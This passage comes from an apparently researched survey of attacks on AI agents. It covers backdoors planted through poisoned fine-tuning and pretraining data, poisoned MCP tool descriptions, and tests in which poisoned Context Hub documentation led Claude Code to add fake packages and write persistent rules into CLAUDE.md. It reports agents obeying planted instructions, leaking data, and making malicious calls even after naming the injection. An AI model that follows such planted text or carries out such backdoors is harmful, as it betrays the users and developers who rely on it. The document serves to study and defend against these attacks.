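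They argue that even the best filter would leave enough poison to matter. This is convincing for the shop, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would have left 158 poisoned trajectories and 100 were enough in the direct attack. For the web, AprielGuard would have left more than 370 examples, which is above the smallest number with any effect (225) but below the number that gave 99.1% (454). It is unknown how well an attack with 370 would work.

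Guardrails applied while the agent was running did little better. On the shop tasks, neither of the two that the researchers tried reduced the attack success rate. On the web tasks, LlamaFirewall lowered it from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian did not lower it.

Watch the Weights, a defense tested on the compromised base models, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved a model's weights. It measures how strongly normal tasks activate those directions and raises an alarm when a task's activations fall outside that range. The method caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless shopping and airline tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so an operator would learn almost nothing from an alarm. The false alarms occurred because the data used to set the normal range did not resemble the real tasks closely enough. A developer with better data might get better results.

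The guardrails' failures all come from checking each message on its own. Sending a customer's address to an outside server can be a legitimate step in one task and theft in another, and the message alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

### Poison at the start of training

Hu and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data can persist in a finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of public web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, was poison.

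Each model then went through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of terminal commands and general conversation, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. This produced an agent that turns a user's request into commands for a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the command.

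The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of text that would occur naturally on the target's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything after the model's release. The table gives the results after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

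| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, Pass@32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, Pass@32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the malicious command. It is a natural measure when an attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent that many people use many times. The single-attempt rate is better for estimating the risk to one user on one occasion and for comparing results with the attack success rates in *Malice in Agentland*. For the largest model, the single-attempt rate is 50.9% and pass@32 is 92.7%.

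Pass@32 can be much higher than the single-attempt rate. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − p)³², so a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would give a Pass@32 of about 44%. The actual figure for the rare trigger was 10.5%, which means the agent was fairly likely to issue the command on a few prompts and almost never did so on the rest.

Hu and colleagues counted it as a success when the command appeared in the model's output, without running it. Another language model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one would have worked as written.

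The controls suggest that the poisoning caused the models to produce the command. Models pretrained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of terminal tasks after clean training, and when the trigger was removed from the test prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Poisoned and clean models also scored almost the same on tests of ability. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% and 58.3% after pretraining.

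Clean training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It rose after fine-tuning because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so it could act on few requests of any kind. Clean training taught the model to use its knowledge, including what it had learned from the poisoned data.

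### Explanations worked better than examples

Half of the poison in these experiments was sample dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other half was ordinary prose explaining that the command belonged with the trigger, as if describing how a system was meant to work. The prose was far more effective, even though the dialogues resemble what the finished agent will see. In the largest model, final Pass@32 with the ordinary trigger was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for dialogues. With the rare trigger, it was 10.5% and 0.0%.

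Hu and colleagues suggest that from dialogues a model learns a habit of response, which later conversations overwrite, while from prose it learns something closer to a belief, which nothing in clean training corrects. The results for the ordinary trigger fit this account. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked 92.0% of the time on new examples of its kind and 92.2% on the examples in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general rule.

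Formatting could explain part of the gap. The attacker in this scenario doesn't know which conversation format the developer will use, so the sample dialogues were in dozens of other formats. In *Malice in Agentland*, where the format matched and little or no training followed, examples of bad behaviour worked almost perfectly.

This result is the most relevant to tool documentation of any in the two experiments. Documentation is prose that explains which command or call suits which situation, and some of the poisoned documents imitated manual pages and changelogs. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would find nothing in them.

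### Whether the number or the share matters

Until recently, researchers usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. On that view, larger models are safer because they train on more data, so an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of it has to write more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

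Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

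The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, extended the finding to tool calls. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 161 times to respond to a trigger by adding a call that stole the user's credentials, varying the number of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most runs acquired it. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually made the malicious call even without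 the trigger, which would give the attack away.

The number matters more than the share, then, but no single number applies to every attack:

| Study | Stage | Behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 documents | 250 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | Fine-tuning | Leaking customer data | 40 trajectories | 100 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Fine-tuning | Leaking the user's goal | Under 225 steps | 454 |
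| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Stealing credentials | Under 750 examples | About 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then three clean stages | Running an attacker's program | 250 documents | 2,500 for a trace; about 500,000 for the main results |

"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned documents needed to teach a given behaviour hardly grows with the dataset. However, 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker wants. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents and whether backdoors survive realistic later training. They found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

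Hu and colleagues' low-dose results suggest that both of these things matter. In five runs with different models and triggers, the final attack success rate with 250 poisoned documents was always zero. The comparison with the gibberish experiments isn't exact, because these documents were much shorter and 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the poison came to 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the gibberish experiments. For the largest model and the rare trigger, pass@32 was then 1.4% and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%.

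Each low-dose result comes from a single training run, and chance has a large effect, possibly larger than that of adding or removing 10,000 documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, for example, final Pass@32 was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Pallakonda and colleagues also found wide variation near their threshold, where four otherwise identical runs had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The 1.4% result shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive at a very low dose, but it would be unwise to infer a trend from it.

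### From these experiments to a tool registry

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows a poisoned registry entry through a training pipeline and into a trained agent. The nearest work on contributed tools, *EVOMAL* (2026), studies agents that write their own skills. When such an agent retrieved a malicious skill, it often used it as a template and copied the harmful part into the new one. Six models did this on 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks where a tool was relevant, and their libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. The corruption spread between files and the models' weights stayed the same, so the result doesn't test the premises about training, but it does suggest that one bad entry can turn into many before a developer collects them.

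The environment poisoning experiment in *Malice in Agentland* tests more of the path from poisoned text to trained model, because the attacker controls only what the teacher reads. But the attacker's text was in web pages and a tool's replies, whereas a registry entry supplies a tool description. To affect the student, a poisoned description would have to make the teacher misbehave, and the resulting trajectory would have to pass the pipeline's scoring. The experiment's web teacher was a Llama model from 2024. A current teacher might obey planted instructions less often, which would let fewer poisoned trajectories reach the student.

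The largest models are also untested. Neither experiment used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the largest model that anyone poisoned in pretraining and then turned into an agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues saw attacks grow stronger with model size and expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, adding claims that one brand was better than its rival. At the highest dose, the smallest model favoured the brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model after pretraining, and 7.4 points more often after clean fine-tuning. For the largest model, fine-tuning reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6. Opinions about brands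 may be easier to overwrite than a response to a trigger that clean data never contains, but this is a guess. Because the two trends are opposite and both come from small models, confident predictions about models hundreds of times larger seem premature.

An attacker's likely share of the data depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents for their main results, roughly an eighth of the number of public skill files that Destefanis and colleagues collected. That many documents would be hard to hide in a registry.

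Getting text into the training data is also difficult. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in an open pretraining dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of comments survived when pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering, for an overall chance of 0.13%. They calculate that getting 250 documents into the dataset would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages. The filters screened for quality and language, and they removed planted comments only slightly more often than real ones. Nobody has measured the survival rate for registry pages, which could be higher or lower than for comments.

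By trajectory count, fine-tuning looks more exposed. A server in Toucan accounts for more than 3,000 trajectories on average, far above the thresholds in the fine-tuning experiments, but those thresholds are for trajectories in which the agent did something harmful. Trajectories that only list a bad description, which the teacher ignored, might teach the student nothing, or even teach it to ignore such text.

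Many pipelines also rewrite what they collect. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase web pages that contained different kinds of poison. Random characters and verbatim repetitions survived in about 1% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and claims in plain prose in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop many classic backdoors but let through much false documentation. No one has tested whether the prose documents of Hu and colleagues would still work after paraphrasing, which would probably disrupt at least their rare trigger.

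Poison is also diluted when a model with a backdoor generates training data for other models. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that, with mainstream poisoning methods, less than 0.1% of the data from a poisoned model contained any poison, because the prompts used to generate it rarely contained the trigger. The paper also examines whether attackers could increase the spread. A model with a hidden backdoor may pass on very little poison, while a model without one can pass on a planted instruction each time it reads and obeys it.

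Removing the visibly bad trajectories might not be a complete remedy. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on artificial agent trajectories raised its rate of leaking confidential information in safety tests from 4.6% to 24.9%. Comparable trajectories that were benign from the start raised it to only 15.5%. The paper concludes that the problem was spread throughout the trajectories, not confined to the harmful actions. The study involved no outside attacker, and even the benign data had a considerable effect, so it is better evidence of the limits of filtering than of poisoning.

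The third premise is therefore well supported for fine-tuning, provided that harmful trajectories get into the data, and the fourth is well supported in small models. The evidence is weakest that a registry entry can lead to a harmful trajectory. Researchers could safely measure how often this happens by copying a registry into a sealed environment, adding descriptions that request a harmless but recognizable action, and running one of the published pipelines. If the action appeared a few hundred times in the finished dataset, developers who train on public registries would have an urgent problem. If it almost never appeared, poisoned descriptions would mainly endanger the agents that read them during a task.

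## Poisoned descriptions read at the time of use

A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never calls it, because the descriptions from all connected servers share one context window. Suppose a user connects an agent to the weather server and an email server. If the weather tool's description contains a false rule about sending email, that rule will already be in the model's context when the user wants to send an email.

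A model can't reliably recognize that it should ignore a rule in a poisoned description. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that an instruction in a description can have the same form as one from the user, and MCP carries no information to distinguish them. Training teaches models to give some sources more weight than others, but they don't always do so.

Users often can't see the problem, because many applications show them only a summary. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP applications in November 2025 and gave only one, Cline, a high rating for showing users a call's arguments. In some approval windows, users had to scroll sideways to read a whole argument. Five of the seven applications accepted tool descriptions without checking them.

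Invariant Labs published its warning about tool poisoning on 1 April 2025, with two demonstrations in Cursor, an AI program for writing code. In one, the agent read private files, including login keys, and passed their contents to a malicious tool for adding numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but hid the stolen text, even in the expanded view. In the other, the agent used a trusted email tool to send the user's messages to the attacker, although the user had named a different recipient. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the call. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but did not include success rates.

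### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large-scale measurement of such attacks. The researchers used language models to help write 1,348 test cases for 45 working servers with 353 tools, and checked each case by hand. In each test, the model received a real server's tool list with one poisoned tool added, followed by a harmless user request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model produced a call that used one of the real tools to carry out the poisoned description's instructions, regardless of the call's consequences.

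The tests covered 20 agents built on 16 models. Four of the models ran both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering), so each counted as two agents. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the planted instruction, so a low attack success rate didn't mean that a model had recognized the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers count this as a failure because such a call is easier to notice, but the attacker's server would still receive whatever the model sent, so the published rates may understate the danger.

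The researchers also took instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tools' replies, and put them in tool descriptions to test Qwen3-8b. The attack success rate was 0.1% with reasoning and zero without it, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for the test cases written for MCPTox. Their explanation is that a reply is the newest text in the context window, whereas a description is one of many that the model read earlier. The experiment used only one small model, so it doesn't show that descriptions are generally a weak place for an attack. It does suggest that a model's score on ordinary prompt injection is a poor predictor of how it will handle tool poisoning.

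### Three different effects

A poisoned description can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, send wrong or private information to a tool, or misuse another, legitimate tool. These errors cause different harms and leave different traces, but benchmarks often combine them into one overall rate.

An agent's choice of tool is easy to influence. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. When one description combined several promotional edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than 11 times as often as the one with the original description. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found that praise with no checkable claims raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini.

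Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the region or language in the request, so praise in a description would probably not overcome that kind of mismatch. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The order of the tools had an even larger effect than praise. Given two identical descriptions, both models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second, so agents make some bad choices even without an attacker.

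A wrong choice may do little harm if both tools do the same job. The honest publisher loses some business, and the other publisher sees the contents of the request.

An agent can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments, as in the demonstration with the redirected email. In MCPTox, attacks that altered an argument succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two kinds of attack that caused a separate malicious call. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered argument is harder for a model to detect because the rest of the call matches what the user wanted.

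Private information can leak through the schema alone. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models tools with a parameter for information that the tool didn't need. The attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases on average and in 98.75% for GPT-5, while instructions planted in descriptions succeeded in only 20.2% on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because the paper's example of an unneeded parameter is for the language model's name, which is not very sensitive, and models might be more careful with a password. Still, models learn from function schemas to fill in parameters, and an extra parameter doesn't look like an instruction to misbehave.

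Shaikh and Montaruli also recorded their highest rate, 51.9%, for attacks on parameters. This figure seems to come from a single scenario repeated across models and agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents), so it is weak evidence about attacks on parameters in general.

Misuse of another tool can do the most damage, because agents often have access to files, email or a command line. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, wrote 32 test cases in which poisoned descriptions contained instructions for actions like deleting files or uploading data. They ran each case five times on eight models in a sealed environment, then checked it for actual damage. Attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o.

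The agents in these tests also completed between 91.8% and 99.8% of the users' requests, so a user who looked only at the result would seldom have suspected anything. Sometimes an agent, usually a DeepSeek or Claude model, noticed the damage afterwards and tried to repair it. This could restore a deleted file but couldn't retrieve stolen data.

### Whether capable models are easier to mislead

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible, because tool poisoning exploits their skill at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions, and some of the evidence is good. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against all four Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 points. Liu and colleagues also saw weaker models escape an attack because they couldn't carry out its several steps.

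The evidence on model size is much less convincing. Without reasoning, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters had attack success rates of 14.0%, 5.1%, 23.7% and 17.2%. The rates don't steadily rise or fall with size, and the models rank in the same order with reasoning turned on. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 84% of users' tasks under attack, almost the best result, but its overall attack success rate was only slightly below average. Attacks that put instructions in descriptions succeeded against it 48.9% of the time, much more often than average.

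Results for newer models make it hard to defend the claim as a general rule. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 18 models through the same 45 scenarios. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.4%, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest, at 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 12.4%. Newer models were safer at one company and less safe at others:

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
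|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |

Some of the newer models also recognized the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests and cited the poisoned description, whereas every model in MCPTox had refused less than 3% of the time. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway.

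Shaikh and Montaruli think a company's investment in safety training predicts resistance better than a model's size or age does. Broader work on indirect prompt injection is consistent with this view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The most likely explanation for the older pattern is that developers made models better at following instructions before they trained them to resist this kind of attack.

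The lowest rates may make some models look safer than they are. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, so newer models may have met similar attacks in training. They also didn't measure how well the models used tools without an attack, so a model that made few tool calls of any kind would look safe. This might explain the low rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model that scored 4.1%.

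Real attackers can also adapt. The competition's 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed.

### Why the same model can score 4% and 90%

Attack success rates for the same model vary widely between benchmarks, as the table shows for four models that appear in more than one. The figures from Zhang and colleagues cover only instructions planted in descriptions.

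| Model | Liu and colleagues | MCPTox | Zhang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 70.9% | – | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | – | 66.9% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3% | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 61.8% | 2.6% | – |

The first row does not show that DeepSeek-R1 became safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. Doing otherwise, they say, is like comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules, but the point applies equally to tool poisoning.

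The studies define success differently. MCPTox required a malicious call through a legitimate tool and excluded invalid outputs from the calculation. Shaikh and Montaruli also counted calls to the attacker's own tool. Liu and colleagues used the strictest standard, actual damage, yet reported the highest rates, so the definitions can't fully explain the differences in rates. Their attacks were probably more persuasive, or their test conditions more favourable to the attacker.

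The measured compromise rate also depends on how runs are judged. In *INFUSE*, a language model classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check classified 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2% on that benchmark because a spending limit had cut its runs short.

The software around the model can also change the result. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 12 setups, 11 of them agent frameworks, and found that none inspected descriptions for planted instructions. Nine had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it seldom completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, had a rate of 34.4%.

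Finished applications differed more. Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on each of seven applications, most of which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four succeeded completely in Cursor, while Claude Desktop blocked three and partly blocked the other. This evidence is too weak to support their claim that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because there were only four attacks and Cursor used its own default selection of models. But the application determines which files the agent can open and what the user sees before approving a call, and a test of the model alone leaves both out.

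Comparing models within one benchmark is safer than comparing them across benchmarks, because each model faces the same attacks and judge. We can reasonably conclude from Shaikh and Montaruli's results that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted their scenarios better than Mistral Large 3 did, but not that either model's rate is the chance that a real attack will succeed.

### Compared with poisoned training data

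| | Description read during a task | Text used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Ends when the agent stops loading the description, unless the agent has saved the instruction | Can survive several stages of clean training |
| Reach | Any agent that loads the description, whichever company made its model | Every copy of the trained model, and possibly models that learn from it |
| Removal | Uninstall the tool or correct its entry | Retrain the model or find a way to remove the backdoor |
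| Evidence | Tests on dozens of models, including commercial ones, and demonstrations in real applications | Experiments on small and medium-sized models, none of which followed a registry entry into a trained agent |

Persistence is harder to compare when an agent has a memory. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, scenarios aimed at an agent's memory succeeded 11.5% of the time. But each test was a single exchange, so the result doesn't show how long a planted instruction would last.

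The reach of a poisoned description also depends on how popular its server is. It may affect nobody on an obscure server, but on a popular one it could affect agents built on many companies' models on the same day.

A poisoned description is far easier to remove than poisoning a model has learned in training, provided that somebody notices it. Deleting the entry from a registry won't necessarily remove it from computers where people have already installed the tool. Uninstalling the tool or retraining the model also won't recover a password that an agent has already sent to an attacker.

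The evidence for attacks during use is much stronger, but it mostly concerns what happens after an agent loads a poisoned description, and it is less clear how often agents load one. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Suspicious wording can be innocent, so the share of deliberate attacks may be lower.

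Attacks that succeed during use also matter for training when the agent is a teacher model. A teacher that follows poisoned descriptions in 40% of tests is far more likely to put harmful examples into a dataset than one that follows them in 0.4%. Developers of open models often use other open models as teachers, as in Toucan. Most of the open models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested had attack success rates above 20%.

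## Tests on a community documentation service

A coding agent often reads documentation for a service that only the program it is writing will call. If that documentation is corrupt, the error can end up in the program and in other files that stay on the developer's computer after the agent finishes. In March 2026, the software developer Mickey Shmueli tested this with poisoned pages for Context Hub, a public registry of API documentation.

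### What Context Hub is for

Andrew Ng, the founder of the online training company DeepLearning.AI, introduced Context Hub that month in a letter titled *Context for Coding Agents*. He wanted to address models' reliance on training data about APIs that soon goes out of date. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that called OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it used an older interface instead of the one OpenAI recommended. The newer interface was already a year old, but the model's training data had far more examples of the old one. Ng had been writing up-to-date documentation for his own agents, and he and a colleague built a shared collection over a weekend to save other developers the trouble.

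An agent uses Context Hub through a small command-line program or an MCP server to search for a service and fetch its page, then writes code from it. A week after the launch, Ng reported in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* that the collection had grown from under 100 documents to almost 1,000. He asked whether coding agents should have their own version of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, and said that sharing knowledge between agents would need strong safeguards for privacy and security.

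### From pull request to agent

Anyone can contribute a page to Context Hub. Under its *Content Guide*, the contributor writes the page as plain text with a few fields at the top, such as a name, a software version and a date. The contributor also fills in the page's trust level, a problem covered in a later section, and then opens a pull request. After a maintainer merges it, a build program checks that the required fields are present, adds the page to an index and copies the file. Agents receive the text as the contributor wrote it.

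The build program doesn't check a page's instructions to agents, so the maintainers have to catch anything harmful. Shmueli found that they merged documentation within hours, and that some core team members merged their own almost immediately. He saw no sign of automated scanning, but SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* quotes him as saying that he couldn't be certain what happened internally. A quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the page, but a collection that grows by about 900 documents in a week leaves little time to review each one.

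Reviewers also can't reject every page that contains commands, because Context Hub asks contributors to put working code first, and most installation guides have to include instructions to install something.

### The 240 runs

In LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026), Shmueli describes writing two poisoned guides, one for connecting an app to bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Each guide required an extra software package that didn't exist. He had checked that PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, had nothing under either name, so the names could serve as harmless markers. Each guide also included a request for the agent to add a rule requiring the package. The rule would go in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project keeps for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

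He uploaded nothing to the live service. He ran Context Hub's build program on his own computer and had its MCP server deliver the guides from the local disk, so agents received them in the same form as genuine pages.

Claude Code ran in an isolated container with Haiku (the smallest Claude model), Sonnet or Opus (the largest). Each model attempted each task ten times at each of four effort levels, which control how much it reasons. Before every run, a script cleared the project folder and restored a short, clean CLAUDE.md. Afterwards, another script searched for the exact name of the fake package.

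| Result, out of 40 runs | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package in the project's code, Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Package in the project's code, Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Package in CLAUDE.md, Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Package in CLAUDE.md, Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warning to the user, Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Warning to the user, Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku used the package every time and never warned anyone. Opus never used it, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it recorded the package in CLAUDE.md as something the project needed.

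That result is odd, because the request to edit CLAUDE.md should have been the more suspicious part of the guide. An unfamiliar package in an installation guide is ordinary, and an agent can only tell that it is fake by checking. But a payment company has little reason to use its documentation to change a project's standing rules. Opus may have treated adding a line to a notes file as less serious than installing new software, though this is a guess.

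Sonnet did better with more effort, putting the package in the code in 11 of 40 runs at the two higher levels, compared with 24 of 40 at the two lower ones. Effort made no difference to Haiku's code, and Opus edited CLAUDE.md more often at the higher levels (10 of 20 Stripe runs, compared with 5 of 20). These differences are rough because each setting had only ten runs. In MCPTox, reasoning made all four Qwen3 models more vulnerable, so there doesn't seem to be a general rule about whether reasoning protects a model.

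### How a model can warn and still comply

Sonnet warned the user in 38 of its 80 runs and Opus in 39 of 80. But Sonnet put the package in the code 35 times and Opus never did, so the number of warnings is a poor guide to whether a model will include the package.

Shmueli argues that a warning doesn't count as resistance, because some Sonnet sessions contained both an explicit warning and the fake package in the project's list of required software. He doesn't say how many. He notes that on the Plaid task Sonnet warned in 48% of runs and added the package in 53%, but these could be different runs. In each of the eight groups of ten Sonnet runs, the number with a warning plus the number with the package in the code is ten or less. In all four Plaid groups the total is exactly ten, as it would be if every run had either a warning or the package but not both. Sessions with both may therefore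 have been rare.

The evidence of overlap is stronger for CLAUDE.md. In four of Sonnet's groups, the warnings and the edits to that file add up to 11, so at least four runs must have included both a warning and an edit.

This can happen because the agent fetches the guide, writes the files one at a time and then composes a reply to the user. A doubt raised in the reply doesn't change the files already written unless the agent goes back and edits them. In these tests, the agent also had instructions to follow the guide's setup steps, so a model could do that, report its doubts and leave the decision to the user. That is defensible if the user reads the reply before installing anything, but it offers no protection if an automated process installs whatever is on the list.

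Opus often did the reverse, leaving the package out of the code without mentioning it. It gave no warning in 41 of its 80 runs, and in at least six of those it had also edited CLAUDE.md. Leaving the package out protects that developer's code, but nobody learns that the page is bad, so the page stays in the registry for the next agent to read. The true number of warnings may be somewhat higher, because a script that matches exact text detects package names more reliably than expressions of doubt, which can be worded in many ways.

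### A rule that outlasts the session

The edits to CLAUDE.md matter because Claude Code loads that file at the start of every session, as *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains. Many other coding agents use a similar file called AGENTS.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent keeps the file's contents in its prompt while it works. These edits are an example of the exception made in the previous section's comparison of attacks, for agents that save a planted instruction. The rule would remain in the project even if the developer uninstalled Context Hub and the maintainers deleted the page.

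The rule could also spread. Developers usually store these files with the project's code, so colleagues who have never heard of Context Hub would get the rule when they downloaded the project. Agents from other companies might read it too. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Cline reads AGENTS.md and two other products' rule files as well as its own.

When an agent first fetches the guide, the rule arrives as output from an outside service, which gives the model some reason to distrust it. In the next session, the rule is among the project owner's own instructions, and nothing in the file shows that it came from a stranger.

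*Bad Memory* (2026) studies prompt injection through project files such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It describes how memory can turn a one-session attack into a durable compromise, and distinguishes these files from the hidden memory that the agent's own software manages. Researchers at Cisco had previously used a malicious software package to alter the hidden memory, and the effect carried over to all of a user's projects and survived restarts. Project files are visible, so a developer who reviews the agent's changes before saving them to the shared project may notice a new line in CLAUDE.md.

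Shmueli labels the spread to other developers as proven, but his tests cover only the first half, in which an agent writes the poisoned rule into CLAUDE.md. The script restored a clean copy of the file before every run, so no agent started with the rule in place. A later session would load the rule, but nobody measured how often the agent would obey it. Opus left the package out of the code even in sessions where it wrote the rule.

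### How far to trust the results

Shmueli has a professional, and possibly commercial, reason to find fault with Context Hub. He develops LAP, an open-source alternative that generates documentation from official API specifications and accepts no text from the community, and he discloses this in his report. A script counted the results, and he kept the files and transcripts from every run, so the conflict of interest is more of a concern for how he presents the numbers, such as the percentages for Sonnet's warnings, than for the numbers themselves.

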